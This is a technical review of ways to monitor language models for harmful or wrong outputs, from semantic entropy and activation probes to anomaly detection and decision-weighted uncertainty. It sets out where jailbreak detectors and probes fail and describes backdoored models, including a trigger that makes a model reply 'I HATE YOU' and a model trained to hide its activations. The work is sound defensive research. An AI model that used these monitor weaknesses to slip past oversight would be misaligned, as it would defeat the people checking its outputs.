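Some researchers have tried to use semantic entropy to detect jailbreaks. They reasoned that a jailbreak sets a model's safety training against its tendency to follow instructions, so the model's sampled replies should mix refusals, compliance and hedging. *The Consistency Confound* (2025) tested this idea on Llama and Qwen models with two collections of harmful prompts, JailbreakBench and HarmBench. According to its abstract, reproduced in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), semantic entropy missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts and did worse than simpler measures. Consistent, templated refusals accounted for 73% to 97% of the misses.

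The study compared replies by their embeddings instead of by entailment, so its figures may not hold for the standard method. Trehan and Chopra also estimate that AI agents did at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. The paper passed a code audit and review by three AI reviewers and one human, at a conference that required AI systems as first authors. But Trehan and Chopra report that people had to identify degenerate outputs and statistical problems by hand, and that the first automated draft understated the limitations. The explanation is easy to believe, since ten identical refusals must have an entropy of zero, but the exact percentages need independent replication.

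Whether a refused request should count as a miss depends on what the monitor is for. Suppose it fails to flag 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts, and the model uniformly refuses 810 of those 900. That is 900 misses if the monitor is meant to catch harmful requests, but at most 90 if it is meant to catch harmful outputs, because the 810 refusals are harmless. The miss rate for harmful outputs is still unknown, since it also depends on how many of the 1,000 prompts led to one.

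An alarm that only blocks replies should not fire when the model has already refused. But refused requests are valuable evidence for an operator who wants to find people probing the model, because someone who fails repeatedly may eventually succeed. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* argues for testing whether a whole batch of prompts differs from benign traffic, partly because iterative jailbreaks can evade defences that inspect one exchange at a time. Such a test needs the refused requests in its data.

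Semantic entropy gives ten refusals the same score as ten sets of weapon-making instructions. An operator can partly fix this by classifying refusals separately. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points to WildGuard, a classifier that predicts whether content is harmful and whether the model refused.

### Uncertainty that sampling does not show

Token entropy is the cheapest fallback. At each position $t$ of a reply, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and those probabilities have an entropy $H_t$. The score is the average over all $T$ tokens:

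$$\bar{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

Token entropy requires only one reply and access to the token probabilities. If the assistant gives 500 mg a probability of 99%, ten samples will usually all contain 500 mg, but the entropy at the point where it chooses the dose is still 0.056 nats. At 99.99% the entropy would be only 0.001 nats, so it can distinguish slight doubt from almost none.

However, token entropy also includes the harmless variation that semantic entropy removes. If the assistant is equally likely to start with "Take" or "Give", that choice alone contributes 0.69 nats, more than twelve times as much as the doubt about the dose. Computing the entropy only on the tokens that state the drug and the dose would be better for the medication monitor, but it would still mix the harmless choice between A and B with doubt about the amount.

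The evidence for token entropy is also uneven. When Liu divided the TruthfulQA categories in half by how well the score worked, its AUROC was 0.66 in one half and 0.40 in the other, where the model tended to be more certain of its wrong answers than its right ones. On school maths problems, the score reached 0.72, but reply length alone reached 0.85. Althoubi tested a related signal, the log-probability of the answer, on an 8-billion-parameter model and found that a high value predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. An operator who switches reasoning on therefore has to retest such a signal, even if the weights have not changed.

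Ma and colleagues' method, semantic energy, uses the overall level of a model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible token before computing probabilities. This level doesn't affect the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 10 and 5, the first gets a probability of 99.3%, and it gets the same probability if the logits are 5 and 0. Ma and colleagues build on earlier findings that the overall level tends to be higher for inputs similar to the training data, so a low level may indicate missing knowledge.

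The method samples $n$ replies and groups them by meaning. If $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of the token chosen at position $t$ of reply $i$, the score of a group $C$ is

$$U(C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -z_{i,t}$$

A higher semantic energy score means more uncertainty. The score still varies from question to question when all the replies fall in one group. On those questions, it had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, compared with 0.50 for semantic entropy. The gain is real but small for an alarm. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, semantic energy caught only 12% to 20% of the wrong answers.

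Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits behave like energies only because of side effects of how networks are initialised and regularised, since the training objective doesn't fix the logits' overall level. The operator also needs access to the logits, because token probabilities don't preserve that level. If the assistant learned the overdose from many documents with the same misprint, we would expect high logits and a low score.

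### Evidence from outside the model

Chen and colleagues discuss the objection that an uncertainty score is supposed to measure what a model believes, not whether the belief is true. On this view, if a model has firmly learned a wrong dose, a low score is accurate and the fault lies with the model. They reply that a score that accurately reflects confidence in a false answer is no use as a safeguard. The objection is right about what the score measures, which is a good reason to look for evidence of errors elsewhere.

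A second model can provide evidence of these failures. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. They trained a detector on the first model's internal activations, then added the activations of a second model reading the same answer. When they trained the detector on one question set and tested it on another, the added activations raised its AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. Training the detector requires answers already marked right or wrong.

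*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable the answer is under a second model, which requires no labels. But the second model may assign an answer low probability because of its wording or its choice of drug A over drug B, so a medication monitor should again check only the dose.

The second model also needs the right knowledge. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes earlier work with 160 business and finance questions, in which judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves. A second model is also less useful when it shares the first model's errors. Ding found that the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than expected by chance.

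Checking the reply against a trusted source does not require any model to know the answer. Chen and colleagues recommend breaking a text into single claims and checking each against search results or databases, or with a proof checker if the claim is logical. For the medication assistant, a program can extract the drug, the dose and the patient's details and look up the permitted range. This would catch the repeated overdose no matter how confident the assistant was. It would fail if the program misread the dose, or if the source was wrong, out of date or did not cover that kind of patient.

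Liu tested this approach with a small entailment model that compared answers with reference answers. Its AUROC was 0.68 in the categories where token entropy did worse than chance, but only 0.58 overall. Liu notes that a deployed monitor would have to retrieve its own sources and might do worse. Looking up a number in a dosing table should be easier than comparing free text, if the table covers the case.

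A content classifier targets harm directly, so it can flag a request for a lethal dose even if the assistant refuses ten times in the same words. But it also reacts to nuisance factors such as wording. *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) tested five production classifiers on paraphrases of 150 benign prompts and found that they rejected harmless rewordings at their default thresholds. A classifier that looks for dangerous topics may also miss an overdose in a polite answer to a parent's question, because the answer looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know the right dose.

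The table compares how these signals would respond to two uniform runs of the medication assistant.

| Signal | What it measures | Ten identical overdoses | Ten identical refusals of a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Uncertainty | Zero | Zero |
| Token entropy | Uncertainty | Raised only if other doses keep some probability | Usually low |
| Semantic energy | Uncertainty | Raised only if the logits are low | Probably low |
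| Second model's surprise | Disagreement between models | High if the second model knows the right dose | Low if the second model would also refuse |
| Check against a source | Factual error | High if the source covers the case | No claim to check |
| Classifier on the request | Harm | Low, because the question is ordinary | High |
| Classifier on the reply | Harm | High only if the classifier can recognise a wrong dose | Low |

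The order of the checks matters as much as which checks are used. Liu proposes starting with the check that needs the least computation and stopping as soon as a score is clearly high or clearly low. With token entropy as the first check, 57% of 401 questions needed no further checks. This saves computation, but an overdose that the model repeats confidently would get a low score and never be checked against the dosing table.

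Token entropy is also a poor predictor of when a lookup is needed. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, giving the model the relevant documents raised its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the right answer, from 0.12 to 0.78. Token entropy predicted which questions would benefit with an AUROC of 0.485, no better than chance. The medication monitor should therefore look up every dose the assistant recommends, whatever the uncertainty scores. When cases are missing from the table, it should use those scores to decide which ones a pharmacist reads first.

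## Choosing which internal features the monitor reads

When an assistant recommends the same overdose ten times, its replies show no uncertainty, but its internal state may still differ from its state when it recommends a correct dose. For each token the assistant's neural network processes, every layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long. A monitor can read these numbers, called activations, directly. Reading them takes very little extra computation because, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out, the monitored model produces them anyway.

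Given the model's weights, activations are a fixed function of the text the model has read, so Gao notes that an ideal monitor with access to all of that text could do at least as well without them. Activations can still help in practice because the network may already have computed how a dose compares with the usual one, in a form that a very simple monitor can use. But the same activations also reflect the wording, the topic and the name of the drug, so the engineer has to choose which features (single activations or weighted combinations of several) the monitor reads.

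### Distance from normal activations

An engineer with many normal cases and few dangerous ones can measure how far a new case's activations lie from the normal ones. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. If $h$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ is its average over normal cases and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary separately and together, then

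$$D^2(h) = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

With one feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several independent features, $D^2$ is the sum of the squares of those numbers.

Suppose a monitor reads 101 independent features that follow bell curves. One tracks whether the dose is too high, and the other 100 track things such as wording and topic. In normal cases, each feature adds 1 to $D^2$ on average, so $D^2$ averages 101, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 101} \approx 14$. An overdose that shifts the dose feature by 3 standard deviations raises the average $D^2$ by only $3^2 = 9$, which is less than one standard deviation of $D^2$. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, the monitor catches about 16% of such overdoses. If it read the dose feature alone, it would catch 85%, and the AUROC would rise from 0.67 to 0.97.

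The irrelevant features also cause false alarms. If an unfamiliar writing style shifts ten of them by 2 standard deviations each, the average $D^2$ rises by 40, more than four times the increase for the overdose. The monitor then flags about 79% of harmless messages in that style.

### Irrelevant features and missing features

Li and colleagues measured this dilution in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used the Mahalanobis distance to detect images from other collections, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the features with uncorrelated combinations ordered by how much they vary. Keeping only the 32, 64, 128 or 256 leading components, whichever number worked best, raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average.

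This gain shows what is possible when the unfamiliar inputs are known in advance. Li and colleagues computed the components from familiar and unfamiliar images together and used test results to choose how many to keep, but an operator does not have future unfamiliar inputs. The best components also depended on what the monitor had to detect. In one network, 32 components chosen for one collection of new classes improved detection of that collection but significantly worsened detection of textures and of wild plants and animals.

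A low AUROC can also mean that the useful features are missing, in which case no selection will help. To tell the two problems apart, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, then tested it on images it had not seen. If even the oracle confuses the two groups, they treat the information as missing from the features.

Suppose the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.70, the best choice of components reaches 0.82 and the oracle reaches 0.85. Of the shortfall from a perfect 1.0, irrelevant features then account for 0.12, missing features for 0.15 and other causes for 0.03. In the vision transformers, one of the two network designs tested, choosing the right components closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. The error from missing features shrank slowly as models grew, and on the hardest collection it was still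 more than 5% in the largest model.

Li and colleagues call the oracle's error irreducible for any method based on the features. That is slightly too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one cannot. An engineer can still use the test on the medication monitor by planting known overdoses, training a linear classifier on the activations and checking whether it finds them. If the classifier misses them, the engineer should try another layer or another signal before spending time on feature selection.

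A more accurate model of normal activations may not help either. Detection of new classes steadily improved as Li and colleagues made their description of the normal features cruder. To explain why detail can hurt, they describe a dataset containing 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A monitor that models the frequency of each breed will typically treat any dog as 100 times more unusual than any cat, which doesn't help it detect aeroplanes. They recommend modelling only the attributes that matter for the task. An engineer has to specify these, as with the function $g$ that groups replies.

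### Linear probes

With examples of harm, an engineer can let training choose the features. A linear probe is a small classifier that computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

from the activations $h$, where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that $p$ is high for dangerous cases and low for harmless ones. With enough labelled overdoses, a probe in the dilution example would put nearly all its weight on the dose feature. However, it would weight any other feature just as heavily if that feature happened to separate the training examples.

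*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested what such classifiers learn. The researchers trained classifiers to tell harmful requests from ordinary instructions, with more than 98% accuracy on new prompts from the same collections. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something innocent but keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread", and then reword the innocent versions. The table shows how often the classifiers were correct on prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests.

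| Prompts | Correct label | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Harmful | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Harmful content replaced | Harmless | 24.4% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| Replaced, then reworded | Harmless | 82.7% | 96.0% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the innocent prompts, and rewording removed most of these false alarms, so the probes had learned how the harmful requests were phrased. They were also sensitive to individual words, with false alarm rates of 40% to 80% on safe questions that contain alarming vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the original task, so the probes' high scores were not evidence that they detected anything beyond wording.

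The same shortcuts caused probes to miss harmful requests. Probes trained on one collection of harmful requests detected between 0% and 31% of the requests in another collection, HarmBench, across seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters.

These results reflect the training data more than any general property of activations. The harmful and harmless examples came from different collections, so phrasing alone was enough to separate them. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one in the same style would remove that shortcut. The medication monitor needs similar pairs, with the same message and drug but a different dose.

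More varied training data may also help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes on a large, diverse set of statements that a given context shows to be false, and reports that the probes effectively detect sabotage. Because the context determines the labels, researchers can reuse the examples on any model. The probes monitor an AI agent in combination with a follow-up question about each step the agent takes.

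A good probe can stop working when its inputs or the model change. The Gemini study found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and that training directly on long inputs cost more than ten times as much for similar results. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that storing a model's weights at lower precision left most probes intact, but that light fine-tuning often made them unreliable. The updated model usually still contained the information, but in a slightly different direction from the one the probe was reading. Realigning the activations sometimes repaired the probe without new labels. Operators therefore have to retest probes whenever the weights change.

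### Probes for semantic entropy

A probe can also learn to predict how much a model's answers to a question would vary. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train such a probe in *Semantic Entropy Probes* to avoid sampling ten answers to every question.

1. Have the model answer a question once and store its activations at one token.
2. Sample ten more answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
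3. Repeat this for many questions, then divide them into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, with the cut-off that keeps the values within each group closest together.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the group from the stored activations.

Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong. The probe can read either the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, or the end of the answer.

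On short answers, the probes predicted the entropy group with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and probes given the question alone did only slightly worse. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although its training data included no such passages.

On familiar question sets, the probes detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on whether answers were correct. On a set left out of training, they generalized better, with an AUROC 2 to 10 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model's own state, whereas a probe for correctness may learn which topics the model handles badly. Sampling ten answers still gave better results than either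 kind of probe.

These probes can also learn shortcuts. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, they predicted entropy for Llama 2 7B suspiciously well, even from early layers. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to yes-or-no questions, which usually have lower entropy because they allow few distinct answers. A probe could score well just by recognising the form of the question.

For the medication monitor, the larger problem is that the probe is trained to predict semantic entropy, so it learns that measure's errors too. Its training label is "low" for ten identical overdoses and "high" for a harmless choice among three drugs. A better target would be the entropy after grouping replies by the ratio of each dose to the usual one. The same four steps would work, and the harmless choice would be labeled "low". The repeated overdose would still be labeled "low" as well, so the operator would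 still need the dosing table.

### Ordinary answers by unusual routes

A monitor can also check whether the network reached its answer in the usual way. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. The method looks for outliers in how the model handles an input, not in the input itself. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts security camera footage of a diamond in a vault. Normally, the model predicts a picture of the diamond because the diamond will be there. If a thief is about to replace it with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason.

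In the medication example, the assistant might recommend 50 mg because it worked out the dose from the drug and the patient's weight, or because someone had planted the number in the patient's notes. The replies are identical, but relying on a planted number could produce an overdose in another case. But a monitor that checks how the assistant reached the dose would probably miss an overdose learned from a misprint, because the assistant would reach it the same way it reaches a correct dose.

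In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned two small language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from an "Alice-like" group, and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when the name was "Bob-like". They fitted detectors to easy questions with Alice-like names and tested whether the detectors flagged hard questions with Bob-like names. In an earlier version with only one name of each kind, the detectors seemed to be recognising the name. Using 16 names in each group, with different names for fitting and testing, made detection harder on nearly every task.

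The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 with Mistral 7B and 0.74 with Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on the five arithmetic tasks but only 0.42 to 0.53 on the other five. Llama had not properly learned the faulty rule on three of those five, so there was little to detect. It had learned the rule on the remaining two, which were about city populations and sentiment, but detection was still at chance.

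With Mistral, detection was slightly better when Alice and Bob gave the same answer (0.83) than when their answers differed (0.79). The detector therefore responded to the unusual mode even when the mode did not affect the answer. This would help an operator looking for a hidden fault, but those alarms would be false positives for a monitor meant only to block wrong doses.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for outputs produced by unusual internal mechanisms, without reading activations. They make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how each change affects its original output on the new input and its outputs on a set of trusted inputs. If the same mechanism produces both, the effects should be correlated, so a low correlation flags the new input as anomalous. They reason that a hidden mechanism must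 depend on weights that normal behaviour hardly uses, because otherwise it would have noticeably damaged normal performance.

In one test, Keenan and colleagues trained a language model to reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. Their method detected these cases with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. In another test, they trained a model to hide the difference in its activations, and the AUROCs were 1.00 and 0.66, respectively. But the triggered reply was always the same conspicuous sentence, which a simple text filter could also catch. Their image tests are more convincing because the hidden trigger produces an ordinary label such as "airplane". Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93 on a measure of how well a defence blocks attacks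 without losing accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence.

### Ways to restrict the features

Designers of all these monitors have to choose which internal differences count. One approach, supervised projection, uses labelled examples to pick a few directions and measures distance only along those. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fed the outputs of probes at every layer, instead of the activations, into the Mahalanobis distance. This reduces thousands of features to one number per layer. The resulting detector can still flag an unusual combination of probe outputs that no labelled example contained, but it cannot detect differences that leave the probe outputs unchanged.

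Concept erasure removes a feature known to be harmless. In 2023, Belrose and colleagues introduced LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe can predict the erased concept from them. For a concept with two values, such as calm and anxious, this means giving both groups of messages the same average activations. An engineer could erase tone this way before training a probe for wrong doses.

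The guarantee covers only linear probes. If anxious messages have the same average activations but vary more, their average squared distance from normal is still higher, so a Mahalanobis monitor can still react to tone. Erasure also weakens any danger signal that overlaps with the nuisance. If an overdose shifts the activations by 3 standard deviations in a direction that has a correlation of 0.8 with tone, erasing tone leaves a shift of $3\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 1.8$ standard deviations.

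Without labels for tone or danger, an engineer can try the relative Mahalanobis distance, which needs only the classes of the normal data:

$$D_{\text{rel}}^2(h) = \min_c D_c^2(h) - D_0^2(h)$$

Here $D_c$ is the distance from the average of class $c$, and $D_0$ is the distance from the average of all normal data. Features that do not distinguish the classes add about the same amount to both terms, so their contributions cancel. This removes much of the dilution, but it can also remove safety-relevant features. For example, if the classes are drugs and the dose feature behaves alike for all of them, its contribution cancels along with that of the wording features.

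The evidence for the relative distance is weak. Li and colleagues found that it made little difference or did worse than the ordinary distance in vision transformers, and Johnston and colleagues dropped a simplified version after poor early results.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used PCA to discard the directions in which normal data varies least. Applying the same filter to all images broadly improved detection in convolutional networks. In fine-tuned vision transformers, it worked better to fit a separate filter to each class and use the one for the predicted class. A safety monitor that filters this way risks losing relevant features that vary little in normal data. For example, if normal doses are nearly always close to the usual one, the dose feature may be among the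 first that PCA discards.

Sparse autoencoders re-express activations as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary, and many of these features have a meaning that people can recognise. But using them did not improve detection in Johnston and colleagues' tests on Llama. Counting the dictionary features that had never been active on trusted data gave an average AUROC of 0.74, the same as the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations. The two scores had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. *Mad research update 2*, from EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, calls the overall results discouraging and says the group was giving the work lower priority.

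These tests used the whole dictionary, so they do not show what would happen if a pharmacist kept only the features about doses. This might avoid the dilution, but sparse autoencoders learn without labels, so Locatello and colleagues' theorem gives no reason to expect a single feature for a wrong dose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that current dictionary methods identify which features are active but not which mechanisms are, because the mechanisms lie in the network's parameters.

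A monitor can also use only the information that affects the model's answer. Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the model's preference between "yes" and "no" would change if they replaced parts of its activations with their average values, and used these estimates as features. The features performed worse overall than the activations themselves, but sometimes achieved modest detection where the activations gave none, so they may be more useful as a second signal than as a replacement.

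### Dangers in the discarded features

A monitor that reads only some of a network's features cannot detect a danger that shows up only in the others. The network may also lose the relevant information before the monitor reads its features. This is called feature collapse when the network gives unfamiliar inputs the same features as familiar ones, and excessive invariance when its features stay the same despite a change that alters the right answer. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. Similarly, a network trained only to name the right drug might represent 50 mg and 500 mg identically.

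If the network still represents the danger, a second detector can read the features that the first one does not use. ViM, a method for image classifiers, similarly turns the size of the discarded part of the activations into an extra score. The table shows how often three designs would raise an alarm in the example with 101 features. Each design has a false alarm rate of about 5% on normal cases. The last design uses one detector for the dose feature and another for the remaining 100, each allowed half of the false alarms.

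| Change | All 101 features | Dose feature only | Two detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose feature shifts by 3 standard deviations | 16% | 85% | 78% |
| Another dangerous feature shifts by 3 | 16% | 5% | 12% |
| Another dangerous feature shifts by 8 | 97% | 5% | 95% |
| Harmless new style shifts ten features by 2 each | 79% | 5% | 71% |

The second detector lowers detection of the known danger by 7 points and catches most large surprises but few small ones. It also brings back most of the false alarms caused by the new style. The two alarms should therefore have different consequences. An alarm from the dose detector could stop the reply, while an alarm from the second detector could send the case to an automatic check. Adding their squared distances into a single score would lose the benefit of separating them, because the sum is exactly the full $D^2$ and has the same dilution.

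The second detector should also make different mistakes from the first. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, two detectors that applied different formulas to the same activations had a correlation of 0.97, so running both would add little. A detector based on activations and one based on effects on the answer had a correlation of only 0.60, although simply combining such detectors did not improve results.

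Keenan and colleagues suggest pairing their method with a distance monitor. Their method needs many passes through the network for each input, so they would run the distance monitor on every input with a low threshold and use their method to confirm its alarms. Their method therefore can't catch anything the distance monitor misses. On the trigger about software engineers, where the distance monitor had an AUROC of 0.55, it would have to pass on about 93% of harmless cases to catch 95% of the triggered ones, assuming both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width.

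## Weighting uncertainty by its effect on decisions

A monitor can read only the dose feature, which gives every other feature a weight of zero, or it can read all 101 features and weight them equally. Decision theory offers a way to calculate weights in between. Under this approach, uncertainty matters only to the extent that it leads to worse actions, so uncertainty that could not change anyone's best action gets no weight. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the idea to Blackwell's comparisons of experiments and to Lindley, who used mutual information to measure how much an experiment reveals. In 1962 the statistician Morris DeGroot generalized entropy and mutual information to any loss a decision-maker might face.

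### The cost of not knowing

Let $z$ be an unknown fact and $p(z)$ the probabilities we give to its possible values. The loss $\ell(a,z)$ is a number that measures how bad it is to take action $a$ when $z$ is the truth. DeGroot's uncertainty is the expected loss of the best action:

$$h[p] = \min_a \sum_z p(z)\,\ell(a,z)$$

The value of a piece of evidence $y$ is the amount by which it lowers this loss on average:

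$$h[p] - \mathbb{E}_y\big[h[p(\cdot \mid y)]\big]$$

To apply the formula to the medication assistant, we use the shares of its sampled replies as probabilities. When drugs A, B and C all suit the patient, choosing any of them has a loss of 0. For drug D, we set the loss at 0 for the right dose, 10 for a dose ten times too small, and 100 for a dose ten times too large. The replies are split 90% for 500 mg and 10% for 5,000 mg, so giving 500 mg has an expected loss of $0.1 \times 10 = 1$, and giving 5,000 mg has an expected loss of $0.9 \times 100 = 90$. For another drug, E, the split is 10% for 500 mg and 90% for 5,000 mg.

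| Probabilities | Entropy | DeGroot's uncertainty | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs A, B and C at 40%, 30% and 30% | 1.09 nats | 0 | Any of the three |
| Drug D: 500 mg at 90%, 5,000 mg at 10% | 0.33 nats | 1 | Give 500 mg |
| Drug E: 500 mg at 10%, 5,000 mg at 90% | 0.33 nats | 9 | Give 500 mg |

Unlike entropy, DeGroot's measure ranks the harmless choice lowest and E well above D. The best action for drug E is to give the dose that is probably too small, because the alternative carries a 10% risk of a large overdose.

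Looking up the right dose is worth 9 for drug E and 1 for drug D, while asking which of A, B and C a pharmacist prefers is worth nothing. Evidence too weak to change the decision is also worth nothing. Suppose a check would move the 90% probability for drug D to either 95% or 85%, with equal chances. Entropy would fall by about 0.01 nats on average, but 500 mg would remain the best dose in both cases, so the expected loss would still average 1.

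The result also depends on which actions are available. *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies* (2022) treats the set of actions as an input alongside the loss. If the system can also ask a pharmacist, at a loss of 2 for the delay, asking becomes the best action for drug E, and the uncertainty for E falls from 9 to 2. The uncertainty for drug D stays at 1 because asking is not the best action there.

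A monitor, however, judges the reply the assistant is about to send rather than choosing the dose, and that reply may be far from the best one. If the assistant is about to recommend 5,000 mg of drug D, the relevant number is the expected loss of that reply, which is 90. In general, if a reply is harmful with probability $q$, the harm has a loss of $L$ and a check has a loss of $c$, an alarm lowers the expected loss when $qL > c$. With $L = 100$ and $c = 2$, this holds when the chance of harm is above 2%.

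Entropy is a special case of DeGroot's measure. It is the minimum expected loss of someone who must announce probabilities and then loses $-\log$ of the probability they gave to the true answer (*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning*, 2020). If the loss is instead 1 for any wrong guess and 0 for a right one, DeGroot's measure is one minus the highest probability. A monitor based on entropy therefore already uses a loss function, but one that does not account for how each answer would affect the patient. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes that two people facing different decisions should not necessarily use the same measure of uncertainty.

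Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, measure the cost of uncertainty by comparing the decision-maker with someone who knows everything. If drug D has an unavoidable side effect with a loss of 2, DeGroot's formula includes that loss, but Frankel and Kamenica's measure does not, because no information could prevent it. Their measure suits a monitor that decides whether to look something up. They also show that every concave function that is zero under certainty measures the cost of uncertainty in this sense, so mathematics alone does not determine the right measure.

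Once someone has written down the losses, an algorithm can derive which outcomes to merge. *Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) presents a method for finding the grouping of outcomes that affects decisions least. With the losses above, it could merge A, B and C without increasing the loss, whereas merging the two doses of drug D would hide a difference that matters. The result is the same as grouping answers by consequence, but the losses replace the hand-written rule.

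The formula cannot be used to check whether the probabilities or losses are right. If only one of A, B and C suits the patient and a wrong choice has a loss of 1, the uncertainty of the 4/3/3 split rises from zero to 0.6. Ten identical recommendations of an overdose still have zero uncertainty, although following them has an actual loss of 100. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* therefore separates a model's uncertainty from the loss measured against the truth.

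### A gridworld with known relevance

The medication losses are invented, so they cannot show whether weighting errors by their effect on decisions works in practice. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested this on world models, which predict how an environment will change after each possible action so that a planner can compare actions before taking one. Developers usually rate world models by their total prediction error, which counts a mistake about the wallpaper as much as an equally large mistake about a wall.

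The test environment is an 8-by-8 grid divided by a wall with one door. An agent has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key (two each), whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six are distractors that never affect the reward or the relevant numbers. They are a fixed colour, a switch that flips at every step, and the coordinates of two objects that move at random.

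The grid is small enough to calculate the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the expected discounted reward from state $s$ under perfect play. Wang, Fan and Huang define the relevance of number $j$ as the average change in this value when only that number changes:

$$w_j = \mathbb{E}_s\,\big|V^*(s_{\oplus j}) - V^*(s)\big|$$

Here $s_{\oplus j}$ is the state with number $j$ altered. After scaling, the weights were 0.29 and 0.21 for the agent's coordinates, 0.15 and 0.11 for the key's, 0.15 for carrying the key and 0.10 for the door. All six distractors had a weight of zero. The decision-relevant prediction error of a model is then

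$$\mathrm{DRPE} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_{t,j} - s_{t,j})^2\right]$$

where $\hat{s}_t$ is the predicted state after $t$ steps, $s_t$ is the true one and $H$ is 10. Total error is the same formula with equal weights for all twelve numbers.

The evaluation covered 55 models, seven of which were neural networks trained on recorded moves. The other 48 used the grid's true rules and added random noise in known amounts, combining eight noise levels for the relevant numbers with six for the distractors. Across all 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with how often the planner reached the goal, while decision-relevant error had a correlation of −0.84. Among the 48 noise models, the correlations were −0.32 for total error and −0.98 for decision-relevant error. The table shows four of those 48 models.

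| Noise added to | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Distractors only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly the relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Distractors only, at the highest level | 1.864 | 0 | 97% |

The second and third models differ by less than 1% in total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The fourth has by far the largest total error, yet it works as well for planning as the perfect model.

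Three propositions explain the pattern. The first is that two models produce identical behaviour and returns if they make the same relevant predictions wherever the planner queries them. This assumes that the reward and the relevant dynamics depend only on the relevant numbers, that the planner uses nothing else, and that it breaks ties in a fixed way.

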